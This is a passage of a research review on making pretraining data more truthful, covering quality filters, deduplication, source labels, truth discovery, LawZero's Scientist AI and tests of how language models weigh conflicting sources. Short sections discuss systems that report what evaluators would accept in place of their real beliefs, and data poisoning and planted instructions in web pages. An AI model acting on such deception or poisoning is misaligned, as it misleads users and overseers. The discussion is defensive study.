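Longpre and colleagues studied filters that scored text for "quality" by its resemblance to reference texts such as Wikipedia and books. They stress that they had no ground truth for quality. Filtering this way improved results on most tasks despite leaving less text to train on, but it also made the models produce more toxic text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such classifiers help mainly by removing bad text, and that the text they keep isn't especially close to the reference texts. Removing bad text is useful, but the remaining pages may still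 be inaccurate.

Style affects the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change only the presentation and keep the information. Under three different classifiers, about 5 to 7 percent of the pages rose above the usual threshold of 3. The rewriting may also have removed clutter or changed some content, so these figures only approximate the effect of style. Rewriting a page of false claims in this way could raise its score too.

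A document's topic also affects its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 26 subject areas and found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives higher scores to some, such as science, so a fixed threshold over-represents them. Other developers select documents by their relevance to benchmarks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) includes a prompt asking a language model whether a document would help answer benchmark-style questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes comparing documents with benchmark examples and typically keeping the top 10 percent of tokens. A page that discusses a benchmark question at length but gets the answer wrong could still match those examples very well.

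These filters also favour some groups' language over others', as Gururangan and colleagues argued in 2022. Islam and Zaman cite an earlier audit by Dodge and colleagues, which found that C4's filtering removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. A reliability filter that relied on style would have the same bias, and would also label the excluded writers untrustworthy.

A few recent scoring schemes include accuracy among their criteria. The prompt reproduced in *TBDFiltering* (2026) gives "Safety & Reliability" a weight of 20 percent, alongside criteria such as grammar. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of French and English models, lists factual reliability and the use of credible sources among its criteria. But its classifier outputs an overall quality score, so clear, grammatical writing can make up for a page's doubtful reliability.

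*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by scoring factual accuracy separately. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose the more accurate of two excerpts from educational web pages. They then trained a scoring model so that the difference between two pages' scores predicts this choice. A page that scores one point higher has a predicted 73 percent chance of being chosen. The best version agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7 percent of new pairs, averaged over six criteria, and the researchers used their scoring models to score 322 million documents. Models trained on the resulting mixtures did better overall on nine benchmarks, but each result comes from a single run and the gains were concentrated in particular tasks.

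The 91.7 percent measures agreement with another language model, not with the facts. GPT-4.1-mini was given only the two excerpts and the instructions, so it could detect a wrong date only if it had already learned the right one or the text contradicted itself. The model being trained would probably learn a well-known fact anyway, because most pages state it correctly, but GPT-4.1-mini may not have learned an obscure one. If most of the web repeats an error, GPT-4.1-mini has probably learned that error too. Truth discovery avoids some of these problems by comparing sources.

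Another limit is how much of a page is scored. Garrod and colleagues capped excerpts at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and the classifiers for Gaperon and FineWeb-Edu also process at most 512 tokens, so an error further down the page can't affect the score.

### Deduplication changes the vote

Deduplication has a more direct effect on contradictory claims because it changes how many texts support each one. Suppose 90 newspapers print nearly the same agency report dating a bridge to 1913, and ten people write their own accounts dating it to 1931. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 1931 a probability of 10 percent. Deduplication would leave only one copy of the report, so ten of the eleven remaining texts would support 1931, and the model would give it a probability of 91 percent.

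Here deduplication works like the discount for copied votes, but it detects copying by matching wording instead of shared errors, so it misses a copier that rephrases everything. If someone used a language model to write 90 different versions of the agency report, few runs of words would match and all 90 would stay in the corpus.

Deduplication can delete a correction. *Reading the News* (2026) describes preparing 21.7 million Swedish articles from publications that often share content. The developers grouped similar articles and kept only the longest in each group. If a newspaper reprinted an article with one date corrected, the two versions would almost certainly be in the same group, and the model would learn the date in the longer one.

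Some claims get extra weight in training because developers don't deduplicate across collections. Donaghy and colleagues left in the overlap between their two main web sources, so a page that appears in both counts twice. Quality classifiers had already filtered both sources, so the extra weight goes to pages whose style and subject those classifiers score highly.

### Telling the model where a text came from

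A developer can instead keep the text and put a label in front of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave an early reason to think this would help. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of biographical information each model stored. In one experiment, only one token in eight came from the useful biographies. The rest came from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once during training, so the model couldn't learn them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, as it had without the other biographies, but its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

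Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token before every useful biography, much like a domain name such as wikipedia.org. They didn't tell the model what the token meant, but the loss of capacity shrank to a factor of two. With 300 exposures to each fact instead of 100, the model trained with the token reached the original capacity, while the model trained without it was still a factor of three below.

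The junk in this experiment was useless but not false, and it never contradicted the useful facts. When it described the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. A popular falsehood on the web is more like this repetitive text, so it wouldn't crowd out other facts, but the model would learn it.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, by Gao, Wettig and colleagues, tested real web addresses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, with each page's domain placed before its text, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing every domain with a random string worked equally well. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on well-known names, although the model could still learn from the text which strings go with which kind of page. Topic labels written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography",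 worked almost as well as domains. Since these labels don't identify the source, much of the benefit probably comes from grouping similar pages.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) labelled FineWeb-Edu text with full web addresses, and their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. This reduction appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With them, the labelled model finished about one point ahead, 47.8 to 46.7. Scores rise slowly with more text, so a small lead can correspond to a large reduction in tokens. Without examples, the two models scored about the same, 46.9 and 46.7. Labels giving a rounded quality score or a broad topic didn't help. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the benefit of the earlier method, which drops the labels for the last tenth of training, perhaps because they used different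 data and tests.

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. When they used unrounded scores, such as 3.7 instead of 4, training on 60 billion tokens again matched ordinary training on 100 billion. These FineWeb-Edu scores rate educational value, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy scores would help. Using the scores and addresses together sped up early training but gave no lasting gain over ordinary training.

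They also tested the parts of the address separately. The domain alone raised the score from the ordinary 46.7 to 47.2, the rest of the address alone raised it to 46.9, and the full address raised it to 47.7. The last part of an address often summarises the page, as in "wiki/Metadata", so some of the benefit comes from knowing the subject in advance rather than who wrote the page.

Researchers have since used labels in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token and was trained with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each text. *MAPLE* (2026) describes training models with the web address, country and continent, then testing them on questions whose answers depend on where the person asking lives. Such labels could help with claims that seem to conflict but are each right in their own country.

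### Faster learning or more truthful answers?

Saving tokens means reaching the same score with less training text, and most of the tests cover general knowledge and common sense. Gao and colleagues also included TruthfulQA, though, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood. The table shows the scores without and with domain labels, in percent. DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of web text.

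| Parameters | Training text | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5 → 51.7 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 → 56.7 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 → 59.8 | 38.1 → 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 57.8 → 58.4 | 35.2 → 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 → 54.0 | 36.7 → 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 → 51.6 | 32.0 → 39.5 |

The average rose every time, but the TruthfulQA score rose only for the 1.6-billion-parameter models. Each result comes from a single training run and at most 1,000 questions, so chance typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. The gain on C4 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller changes could easily be noise.

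TruthfulQA is also a poor guide for models this small. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, though the model improved on almost everything else. In another comparison, a model trained with labels until the end had the worst average, 50.3, but the best TruthfulQA score, 41.0. A model that hasn't learned a popular falsehood can't repeat it, so a model that knows less can score higher.

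Gao and colleagues also tried putting an invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, before the TruthfulQA questions. This raised the labelled model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so training with labels hadn't made the model respond more strongly to the address. The choice of address mattered more on a test of common-sense questions, where the labelled model scored 60.9 with a trivia website's address and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content.

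The only comparable evidence from Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi is a set of ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o of how their models completed sentences about health and history. The ratings combined correctness with coherence, reasonableness and relevance, so a fluent but false completion could still score well. Their examples also show that a label can make an answer worse. When steered strongly towards the label "Fashion & Beauty", a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of "his taste in makeup".

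There is fairly good evidence for faster learning, but only thin and inconsistent evidence for more truthful answers. Researchers could test truthfulness better by training two models, one with source labels and one without, on real web pages that contradict one another about facts with known answers. They would then compare the models on questions where most pages are wrong but the usually accurate sites are right. The experiments on implicit meta-learning suggest that labels could help with such questions, but they used artificial data.

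### What a truth discovery pipeline would need

A developer could estimate reliability from the corpus itself and then use it to filter or label. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust did the estimating for a fixed list of relations. For a training corpus, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Keep a record of copies.** Deduplication should store the address of every copy it removes, because the later steps need to know who repeated whom.
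2. **Extract the claims.** A system such as Claimify uses a language model to split each document into statements that make sense alone. It has to skip fiction and notice who is speaking, or an article debunking a hoax will count as a vote for it.
3. **Match the claims.** Statements about the same data item need a common form, with dates attached so that outdated values don't count as errors. Alternatively, a model can judge whether each document supports or contradicts a claim. *ConflictScore* (2026) does this for documents that a model uses as evidence, but treats them all as equally reliable.
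4. **Score sources and claims together.** An algorithm such as ACCU would do this, with copy detection, separate accuracies by subject, and some anchors. Sites with few claims need a cautious starting estimate.
5. **Drop, reweight or tag.** The developer applies the scores to the documents.
6. **Test the result.** Two small models, trained with and without the scores, should answer questions on which the raw majority is wrong.

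The choice in step 5 makes a large difference. Suppose 40 pages from sites with an accuracy of 0.9 give a bridge's true date, and 100 pages from sites with an accuracy of 0.6 all give the same false date. A model that learned only the frequencies would give the true date a probability of 0.29. Dropping every site below 0.7 would raise that probability to 1, but would also remove everything else on those sites, most of which is true. Sampling each page in proportion to its site's weight in a vote, which is log(A/(1−A)) for a site with accuracy A, would raise the probability from 0.29 to 0.68. Tagging would leave it at 0.29 unless the model learned what the tags mean.

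If each claim had its own score, developers could leave a sentence that is probably false out of the loss and still train on the rest of the page.

Compute is the main obstacle for small models. In *Gaperon*, a small classifier scored 6.5 billion documents in about 2,800 GPU hours. Language models are far slower. Gao and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to write a topic of a few words for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Extracting every claim would take more compute because the model would have to write much more.

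Reading the corpus with an extractor adds proportionally less compute when the model being trained is larger. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. An eight-billion-parameter extractor needs 16 billion operations to read a token, compared with 9.6 billion to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on it and 600 billion to train a 100-billion-parameter model. For the largest models, reading the final corpus would add only a few percent to the training compute, although generating and matching the claims would add more.

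No developer appears to have published a full run of such a pipeline on a training corpus. The closest existing tools are models that score the reliability of single pages. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to score articles from 0.1 to 1. Their labels started from outlet ratings by Media Bias Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Most of these ratings were high, so the researchers created less reliable examples by damaging articles, and labelled each one with its original rating multiplied by the estimated share of information that survived.

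If an outlet has a rating of 0.9, an article with altered numbers gets a label of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and one with stray punctuation gets 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83. On articles from outlets it hadn't seen in training, the model's scores differed from the labels by only 0.09 on average, but the labels partly measure how damaged the text looks. Reducing every word to its stem lowers an article's label by 38 percent, even if every fact can still be recovered. A well-written false article from a trusted outlet keeps the outlet's full rating.

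Tests on outside collections of fact-checked claims are more informative. With a cutoff of 0.5, TRACE classified between 71 and 82 percent of claims correctly, 3 to 6 points above the best alternative in each comparison. An error rate of 18 percent or more would do harm in a filter, because wrongly rejecting unusual but true claims would remove pages that are already scarce in the corpus. Chandra and colleagues designed the model for people using a search engine and did not test it on pretraining data.

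### Removing or labelling?

The case for removal is strongest for text that contains little useful information, such as spam and broken pages. Removal also doesn't depend on the model learning to use reliability labels. A model can't learn a falsehood from a corpus that doesn't contain it. If the falsehood is labelled instead, training on it still changes the model's parameters, and the model may repeat it when a user's question comes with no label.

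But filtering permanently removes text from the corpus based on an uncertain estimate. Truth discovery can give low scores to honest specialists and to the first sites to report a change. If a filter removes them, the model never sees the minority view, and nobody can tell from the remaining corpus that the majority was wrong. Labelling sources instead keeps the conflicting claims in the corpus.

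Pretraining data also needs to cover what false sources say. A model can't recognise a hoax that its data never mentions, or explain to a worried parent where a vaccine rumour came from. The nearest evidence on filtering is from Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text made models produce less of it but also perform worse on a wide range of questions. Removing false text may have different effects, and nobody seems to have run that experiment.

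Labelling documents with their web addresses takes little work, since most corpora already store them, but it helps least with small sites. In DCLM, sites with more than 100 documents supply 65 percent of the text. The rest comes from smaller sites, and a model can't learn much about those from their names alone. A reliability score could pool evidence across these sites, though the model would then depend on the score being right.

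A developer could also combine the two methods by labelling pages for most of training, then using only the more reliable ones for the final unlabelled stage, much as the Index developers already save more of their books and papers for late in training. LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, has proposed a more thorough kind of labelling, in which the model treats each text as somebody's claim.

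## Could a model be trained to treat every text as somebody's claim?

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes slightly more likely to write it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes training a model on "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is flat" instead. That sentence is true regardless of the Earth's shape, and the model has to work out why the society said it. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, called Scientist AI.

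LawZero's main concern is safety, and it wants a model that makes predictions without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument for such a model. Much of the paper is about how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous model. The design also needs a way to infer what is true from what people have said, so it is related to truth discovery.

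### Rewriting the training data

The first step converts raw text into statements that are all supposed to be true. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation. Bengio (2025) called it truthification in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

Most text becomes a communication act, a record of what a source said, with the author, venue and date. A sentence X becomes "source S asserted X". This works even for text that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

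Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements get plain factual wording. Everything else, including the claims in a scientific paper, counts as a communication act by default.

The model can also use factual wording for a hypothesis, a statement whose truth it has to estimate. A user can therefore ask whether the Earth is flat in factual wording, to get the model's own probability, or ask about it as somebody's claim, to get what some person would say. In Bengio's view, an ordinary language model can answer only the second kind of question. Labelling pages with their web addresses doesn't create this distinction, because the model still learns to continue the page.

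### Explaining why somebody said it

Bengio and colleagues want the model to approximate the Bayesian posterior over all statements, which nobody can compute exactly. This posterior is the probability of each statement after updating a prior over possible explanations of the world on the whole dataset. They suggest a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions.

A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for a record. For a record of an analyst predicting a company's success, it might propose that the analyst owns shares in the company. Whenever a record has the form "S asserted X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hidden statements. The model assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them to predict the record, and training adjusts the probabilities when the predictions are poor. The model must therefore assign X a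 probability even if nothing in the data ever confirms or refutes it.

This is the same joint inference as in truth discovery, but ACCU gives each source a single accuracy, and LieLCA covers only the kinds of error its designers built in. In Scientist AI, any sentence can serve as a reason for an error or a lie, and a single hidden fact can explain records from many sources and languages. Hidden facts must also be consistent with one another. Two people can assert opposite things about whether a factory leaked, but it can't both have leaked and not leaked.

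### Two outlets and a chemical leak

Suppose outlet A reports that a chemical plant leaked on Monday, and outlet B reports that it didn't. A is right 80 percent of the time and B 90 percent, and the probability of a leak was 0.5 before either report. If we use only these accuracies, A's report multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and B's denial multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

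Suppose other records show that the plant's owner also owns B. B may protect its owner, in which case it would deny a leak whether or not one happened. Suppose the model initially gives this explanation a probability of 0.5, which it might have learned from how other newspapers cover their owners. If the plant leaked, B denies it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If it didn't leak, B denies a leak with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. B's denial now multiplies the odds of a leak by only 0.55/0.95 = 0.58, so the probability of a leak is 0.70. The probability that B protects its owner rises to 0.79.

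The data then include an air monitor reading, in factual wording, that is 20 times as likely after a leak as without one. This raises the probability of a leak to 0.98 and the probability that B protects its owner to 0.90. The next time B denies bad news about its owner, the denial will barely change the odds that the news is true, multiplying them by 0.92. B's football results keep their full weight. Truth discovery can imitate this by giving B a separate accuracy for each subject, but only if somebody defines "news about B's owner" as a subject in advance.

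The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two reports alone would give the leak a probability of 0.46, and the model would lean slightly towards B. In a real Scientist AI, a neural network would estimate these probabilities, with errors of its own, rather than calculate them explicitly.

### What the argument takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues list the requirements the conversion step must meet but give no finished algorithm for it. They also require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but do not choose one. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation. They also assume that some explanation the model can consider is correct, and that nobody has selected the data to steer the result.

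Bengio and colleagues call a model honest if it reports the posterior without answering strategically. An honest model can still be wrong, because a bad prior or poor data can make the posterior wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the model will rarely be confident when the posterior is uncertain, and should answer "unknown" instead. This offers no protection when the posterior assigns high probability to a false claim, for instance because every surviving record of an event comes from one side.

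The converter also has to identify correctly who claimed what. Unlike Google's Knowledge-Based Trust, Scientist AI doesn't model misreadings separately, because its training data treat "S asserted X" as observed. If the converter mistakes a newspaper's quotation of a minister for the newspaper's own view, the model will be trained to explain a claim the newspaper never made. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checks on data quality and more caution in safety-critical uses. Today's language models extract claims far more accurately than Google's extractors did, but even a low error rate would produce many errors in a large corpus.

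### Who decides what counts as verified?

The designers of the converter decide which texts count as factual records. A factual record's probability is in effect fixed at 1, so no amount of contrary testimony can overturn it. This helps when the record is right, but it makes an error in a record much worse than a false claim on a website, which the model can explain away.

The boundary between verified facts and claims is hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, yet it is neither a single measurement nor a proof, and elsewhere they say that scientific theories should enter the data as communication acts. Measurements are also hard to classify, because most reach a training corpus through somebody's report. If a laboratory invents its results, a converter that accepts them as measurements will present them to the model as fact. A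 stricter converter would record only that the laboratory reported those results, but treating all reported results this way would leave very little factual data outside mathematics and computing.

A first version might use a looser rule. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours, suggested having language models collect facts that 99.9 percent of people would accept, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was the plan, though the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to such a system. Relying on near-universal agreement is a reasonable way to get a prototype working, but popularity would then decide what goes into the one category of data that the model has to accept as true.

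Moral and political claims cause less trouble than one might expect. People can agree on whether a given person said "torture is wrong" even if they disagree about whether the statement can be true or false. The converted record states only that the person said it, so it avoids the dispute. Bengio and colleagues also promise accuracy only for claims that have a definite answer.

### "X is true" or "people would say X"?

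Outside mathematics and science, the model would see almost no statements worded as plain fact, so it might learn the wrong meaning for that wording. If it learned that "X is true" means "well-informed people would say X", it would still predict most records well, and its answers would be wrong only where well-informed people are mistaken.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden statement has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all at once, so a meaning that drifts from the ordinary one should need extra description to explain the same data. They present this as an assumption for experiments to check. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the research was most likely to prove hard, Bengio named this drift in meaning, which the arguments against it couldn't completely rule out.

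Krestnikov's result on consistent false rules is a reason to take the worry seriously, because "people would say X" is also a consistent rule. The comparison isn't exact, because nothing in Krestnikov's training texts contradicted the false rule, whereas measurements and proofs would sometimes contradict popular opinion.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. One system might report its real belief about the sunshine, and another might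 give the answer its evaluators would judge to be true. If both give the same answers on everything the developers can check, the developers can't use feedback to tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Ward co-wrote both papers.

The theorem rules out certainty, but a method could still usually work. The theorem applies to training that favours none of several equally capable systems, and the reply about shorter descriptions amounts to saying that training would favour one. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, and argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution. For estimating source reliability, though, the difference between truth and expert opinion matters most in the cases where a reader would want help.

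The paper suggests ways to test for drift. Researchers could word the same claim as a fact and as a communication act, then check that the answers differ where they should. They could also check that paraphrases get the same probability and that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities. A model that had learned "people would say X" might pass the paraphrase test, so the most informative questions would be ones that most people are known to get wrong.

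### Testimony that somebody has coordinated

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical essay from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine the internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They argue that an ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on converted data would mainly learn about the people making it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the better explanation for the text would be that a group of people hold false beliefs, since this also fits everything else known about the planet.

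The model can go further than ACCU here because it can consider coordination as an explanation for agreement. Suppose ten websites, each right 80 percent of the time, all report the chemical leak. If they err independently, their reports multiply the odds of a leak by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that one operator runs all ten and would publish the story whether or not it was true, the factor drops to about 12. With a hundred such websites, it is almost exactly 1, because a hundred independent sources that each err one time in five would practically never be unanimous. The model also has to consider innocent reasons for agreement, such as a fact being easy to check, or it would distrust every undisputed claim.

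The flat Earth claim is an easy case because so much other evidence contradicts it. For an obscure event that only the coordinated websites describe, the records might fit a true story and an invented one equally well. The posterior then depends on the prior, for the same reason that no algorithm could identify the honest websites from their claims alone. Unlike such an algorithm, Scientist AI can also use other evidence, such as who owns the websites and when they first appeared, if the data include it.

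Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection against planted text. A planted page would enter the data as a record that some website said something, and an instruction hidden in it would be another quotation. But their formal argument doesn't cover deliberately manipulated data, and they accept that the design doesn't rule out attacks on the converter or on the training data as a whole. When an audience member raised poisoning in 2025, Bengio answered that developers would use factual wording only for data they were sure of, and would have to verify that a page came from the website named in the record. An attacker would then gain most from getting a falsehood into the factual category.

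### Cost and progress so far

Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for ordinary language models, because it can use the same raw text and kinds of neural network. Running Scientist AI as a monitor beside an existing model would mean training two models, and Bengio agreed with Wiblin's estimate that this would roughly double the computing cost. A monitor that only predicts harm might cost less.

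Two further costs are harder to estimate. A language model would have to convert the entire corpus, much as it would for a truth discovery pipeline. Evaluating the hidden statements could cost more, because if the Explainer proposes ten for every record, the model has to evaluate about eleven statements instead of one. Bengio and colleagues also say the model should not start from an existing language model, which rules out the cheapest way to build it. They do think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

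LawZero has published mainly theory. The March 2026 essay described the work as under way, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's July announcement of the formal paper, proposed experiments but reported no results. The only experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether ordinary language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. In November, the Canadian website Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

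In a small experiment on conflicting sources, researchers could invent a world and write thousands of documents about it. Most sources would repeat certain falsehoods, and a few measurements would contradict some of those falsehoods. The researchers would train one model on the raw documents and another on the converted ones, then run ACCU on the same claims for both. The second model's results on the falsehoods that no measurement contradicts would show whether it had learned which sources to doubt, or only what most of them say.

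## How well do language models judge sources on their own?

LawZero has yet to show how Scientist AI handles conflicting sources, but several research groups have tested ordinary language models on them. The researchers put the sources in a prompt, without any reliability scores, and record the model's answer. A source's name changes the answer, usually in a sensible direction. Repetition, a scholarly style and precise figures also change it, sometimes more than the name does. A model that can say which source is better often fails to use that judgment when it answers.

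### Which sources models favour

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt held two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick an answer. The researchers measured how much source labels changed the probability of each answer. For example, if labeling one table as from a government agency and the other as from a social media user raises the probability of the agency's answer from 0.50 to 0.60, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

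All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age or gender made little difference. The test can't show whether this reasonable-looking ranking is right, because the sources were invented and have no track record. Nothing in the tables showed which claim was correct, yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13 percent.

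*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models using the names of real sources. Each model saw two equivalent articles or papers under different source labels and was asked to choose the better one. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for papers on health but 19 percent for papers on computer vision, so they can treat a source's expertise as limited to a subject. But their preference can also depend on which of a source's names they see. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its name but only 53 percent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model might therefore prefer an impostor with a more familiar-looking handle to the real organisation.

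Khan and colleagues also had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The experiment didn't measure the articles' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the names led the models to choose worse articles.

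Some labels have a plainly unfair effect. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model declined 46 percent of the time to assess a source described as Black, compared with 9 percent for a source described as white, even though the prompt gave both a reliability of 0.8. When the model did assess them, it rated the Black source slightly higher, but the refusals lowered that source's average credit to 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the white source. The averages were equal for two male professors, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the description.

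### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then compared social media users, whom the models had ranked low, with a government agency. The table shows how much each of three arrangements changed the models' preference on average.

| Arrangement | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

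In the first and third arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. A switch can be justified if two separate people agree. If the agency is right 90 percent of the time and each user 80 percent, a weighted vote favours the users by 16 to 9. If each user is right only 70 percent of the time, it favours the agency by 9 to 5.4. But showing the users' table twice instead of once doesn't change that vote, and the third arrangement has no second user, so the models were mostly responding to repeated text.

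Deduplicating the pages before the model reads them would remove such copies, but not reworded ones. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better: they trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to answer as it would have without the repeated table, and also gave it a prompt about credibility. On conflicts between governments and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, although the fine-tuning data included neither kind of source.

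Misleading text can also make a model give wrong answers about facts it seems to know well. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With misleading context in the prompt, its accuracy dropped to 33.8 percent. In another test, as more simulated colleagues gave the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent when the model also knew related facts, and from 76 to 60 percent when it didn't.

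### Sources that deserve no weight

Sometimes a search turns up only a bad source. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and other sources. They gave each document a matching web address and told the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives failure rates in percent for the 4chan documents.

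| Situation | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4chan answers the question | 90.5 | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| 4chan contradicts Britannica | 18.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The model writes a summary from both | 45.7 | 19.7 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 40.7 |

In the first situation the right response was "I don't know", and in the third a model failed if its summary included a fact found only on 4chan. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, almost always followed Britannica when it disagreed with 4chan. When they saw only the 4chan figure, they repeated it nearly every time. Evidently, a model that can rank two sources can't necessarily reject one, so its ranking ability doesn't help when a system shows it only a single passage.

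Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24 percent of the pairs. It answered "I don't know" on 22 percent and seldom gave the unreliable site's answer, so most of its failures came from excessive caution, which does less harm than believing an unreliable source.

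### Impressive statistics

A source can also look reliable because it describes its methods. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked for a single estimate. In one scenario, an analyst says a company keeps 75 percent of its customers, while a senior partner, a bank and a customer say 45, 48 and 45 percent.

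The Source Preference Index measures how much weight the model gives the analyst's figure. It is (y − c)/(a − c), where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the average of the other three, 1 if it equals the analyst's figure, and 0.25 if it is a plain average of all four sources. Here a is 75 and c is 46, so an estimate of 60 gives (60 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 14/29, or about 0.48.

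When the analyst stated only the figure, the figure had almost no influence. In other versions, the analyst described 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and gave a 95 percent confidence interval, the range that should usually contain the true value. One version gave a believable interval of 72 to 78 percent, and another gave 74.97 to 75.03 percent, which is impossible with so few accounts. The margin of error for 2,400 accounts is about 1.7 points either way, and shrinking it to 0.03 would take about eight million accounts. The table shows the average index over this scenario and two others, on advertising returns and the spread of a disease, when the analyst disagreed with everybody else.

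| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
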